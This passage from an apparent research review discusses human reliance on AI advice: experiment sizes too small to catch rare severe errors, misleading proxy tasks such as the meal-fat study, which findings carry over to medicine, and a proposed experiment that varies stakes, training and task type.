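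An experiment of ordinary size would probably detect the benefit and miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy, researchers would need about 780 decisions with AI and 780 without. To have the same chance of detecting the rise in severe errors from 2 to 3 per 1,000, they would need about 39,000 of each. (Both figures use the usual 5% significance threshold and treat every decision as independent.)

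Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. The AI-assisted advertisements had better text and worse images, and they did about as well overall. An advertiser may accept that trade-off, but a hospital could not accept more dosing errors in return for clearer medical notes.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of error into one measure, with each kind weighted by how much harm it is expected to do. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a patient and a hospital manager may disagree about how many needless blood tests are as bad as one missed heart attack.

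### The trouble with stand-in tasks

Even a small change to a task can change the result. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments in which online workers looked at photographs of meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one, 183 people predicted the AI's decision about a meal's fat content. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

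| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Lists of ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | – | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with lists of ingredients | – | 48% |

A designer who tested only the prediction task would have misjudged what people wanted when they had to decide for themselves. The people judging meals preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes, so a designer who only asked for their preference would have chosen that explanation.

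Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task demanded more attention, because someone predicting the AI's answer has to study the explanation, while someone judging a meal can ignore it. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. The researchers think talking through each choice made participants think harder about it. Doctors who know researchers are watching them in a simulation might likewise check advice more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

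Both groups were online workers who saw the same photographs, so changing the question was probably enough to reverse the preference. Moving from meals to tumours changes far more than the question. These experiments show that a result may not carry over even between similar tasks, though they don't show that every stand-in task is misleading.

Lai and colleagues add that researchers often choose a task because data is available. In many experiments, for example, participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend, partly because public datasets of defendants exist. Far fewer experiments are about hiring, where public concern about AI is also high but data is scarce.

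Their survey also separates tasks by what determines the right answer. Whether a photograph shows a train is a matter of human judgement, so an ordinary person can usually check the AI's answer by looking. But a growth is malignant because of its biology, and if an AI finds an unexpected pattern in a scan, a doctor may not be able to tell whether it is a sign of disease or a coincidence in the data. Findings about how people correct an AI that labels photographs therefore need to be retested before a hospital applies them to diagnosis.

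Researchers know about many of these problems. In about half of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers acknowledged the limits of using lay people, or tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Of the 97 papers in the review by Kaur and colleagues, 36 described using payments for a particular purpose, most often to make the experiment more realistic. Only 12 discussed how the payments might have affected their results.

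### The case for transfer

Some mistakes appear in almost every setting where researchers have looked for them. People accepted wrong advice in online puzzles, written medical cases and the care of real patients.

Under-reliance is just as widespread. Online workers judging hotel reviews, clinicians in the kidney-disease trial and staff at the Kenyan clinics all rejected much good advice. The rates aren't comparable, because the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the cases differed, but over-reliance and under-reliance clearly aren't confined to unmotivated participants in online experiments.

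Time pressure made both lay people and pathologists rely more on advice already on the screen, so the effect seems to carry over to experts. No patient depended on the pathologists' estimates, so this doesn't show whether the effect also carries over to real stakes.

Expertise also made little difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, where the estimate for synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. This is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, because the studies of experts used different tasks from the others. But it does not support the idea that experts generally avoid negative synergy.

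*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) tested whether people react more strongly to poor performance in a medical setting than in another. Poor performance reduced trust, with no detectable difference in the size of the reduction between the two settings. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the reaction is the same everywhere. The participants were online volunteers who only imagined receiving the advice.

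Quiz results could overstate how often professionals who can do the work unaided would over-rely on AI. Without AI, participants judging the meals were right only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so some of those who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone.

Experiments with simple tasks also cost less. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $5 for about ten minutes of judging meals, so paying eight groups of 100 people would cost $4,000. Everett and colleagues offered physicians $199 for an hour's session, and at that rate 800 participants would cost up to $159,200. Few research teams can afford a large study of specialists, and a small one can easily miss a moderate effect.

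Cheap experiments are a sensible way to narrow down which designs to test on experts. Researchers could test ten ways of presenting advice on thousands of online workers, then test the best two or three on doctors. This risks discarding a design that fails with amateurs but would have helped experts, such as a detailed explanation that only a specialist can check.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Does it carry over to high-stakes work? | Reason |
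|---|---|---|
| People follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice | Plausibly | Both mistakes appear in quizzes, written medical cases and real care |
| Hurried people rely more on advice already on the screen | Plausibly | Lay people and pathologists both did so, though without real consequences |
| A particular rate of over-reliance | No | The rate depends on the AI's errors, the person's skill and how easily they can check |
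| A higher average score means a better result | No | A few severe errors can outweigh many small improvements |
| It pays to produce many versions and keep the best | No, unless someone can recognise a dangerous version in time | A patient receives one treatment, not the best of ten |
| People produce 50% more each when they work with AI, as Ju and Aral found | Untested | Faster output may only create more work for whoever checks it |
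| AI agents that criticise each other's ideas do better, as Luan and colleagues found | Untested | Judges rated the ideas, but nobody tried them |
| Human-AI combinations do relatively better on creation than on decisions | Untested | Nobody has separated task type from relative competence and stakes |
| Behaviour with a small bonus predicts behaviour when a life is at risk | Untested | The experiments that varied the stakes used only small payments |

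The result for AI agents that criticise each other deserves particular caution. Their discussion ended when one agent gave an idea full marks. That is a reasonable way to improve a cafeteria proposal, but two copies of the same model may share a mistaken belief about a drug, and their agreement would then increase confidence in that belief without providing any evidence for it.

### Separating stakes from expertise and task type

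Two existing experiments offer parts of a better design. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), 905 people each decided whether a human or an AI should do 63 tasks, of which 21 were labelled low stakes, 21 medium and 21 high. The study used 945 combinations of task and label, three times the 315 tasks in an earlier version without labels, so each task probably appeared with every label. If so, responses to the same task could be compared at different stakes. But participants did none of the tasks themselves, and labels are a weak substitute for real consequences.

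Johnson had participants actually do the task, and kept it the same while changing the bonus and the story about the disease. However, the bonus depended on the total score, so no single decision carried high stakes, and all the participants were lay people doing one kind of task.

A fuller experiment could vary stakes, expertise and task type independently. Researchers could invent a disease, so that nobody starts with any knowledge of it, and assign each participant at random to one version of each feature:

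| Feature | Lower or simpler version | Higher or more open version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A severe mistake can cost another participant 10 cents | A severe mistake can cost another participant $50 |
| Expertise | One hour of training | Two days of training |
| Task type | Choose one of four treatment plans | Write a treatment plan |

This gives eight groups. To limit the cost, the researchers could apply the penalty to only one randomly chosen decision per session. Participants would still have to treat every decision as if it might count. The loss would fall on someone else, as it does in medicine, although a $50 loss is far less serious than a death.

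The AI's competence relative to the participants' also has to stay constant. Two days of training would make participants better at the task, so an AI that matched the beginners would be weaker than the experts. The researchers would need to measure each group's unaided accuracy first and then adjust the AI to match it. They would also need to give every group the same time limit and feedback.

Participants would answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, as in the judge-advisor design. Graders would count minor and severe errors separately, without knowing which group each plan came from. Dangerous cases would have to be much more common than in real life. Otherwise, it would take tens of thousands of decisions to draw any conclusions about severe errors.

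If people with the same training and task relied on wrong advice more when $50 was at risk, the higher stakes would be the cause. The type of task would be the cause if teams with a matched AI came closer to synergy when writing plans than when choosing them. The formula from Holstein and colleagues predicts that higher stakes reduce over-reliance mainly among people with enough training to check the advice.

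The researchers could then repeat the experiment with doctors and realistic medical cases. In a hospital, they could not control how dangerous each patient's illness was, but they could randomly vary whether doctors saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Comparing routine and life-threatening cases would show whether this timing matters more when a patient's life is at risk.
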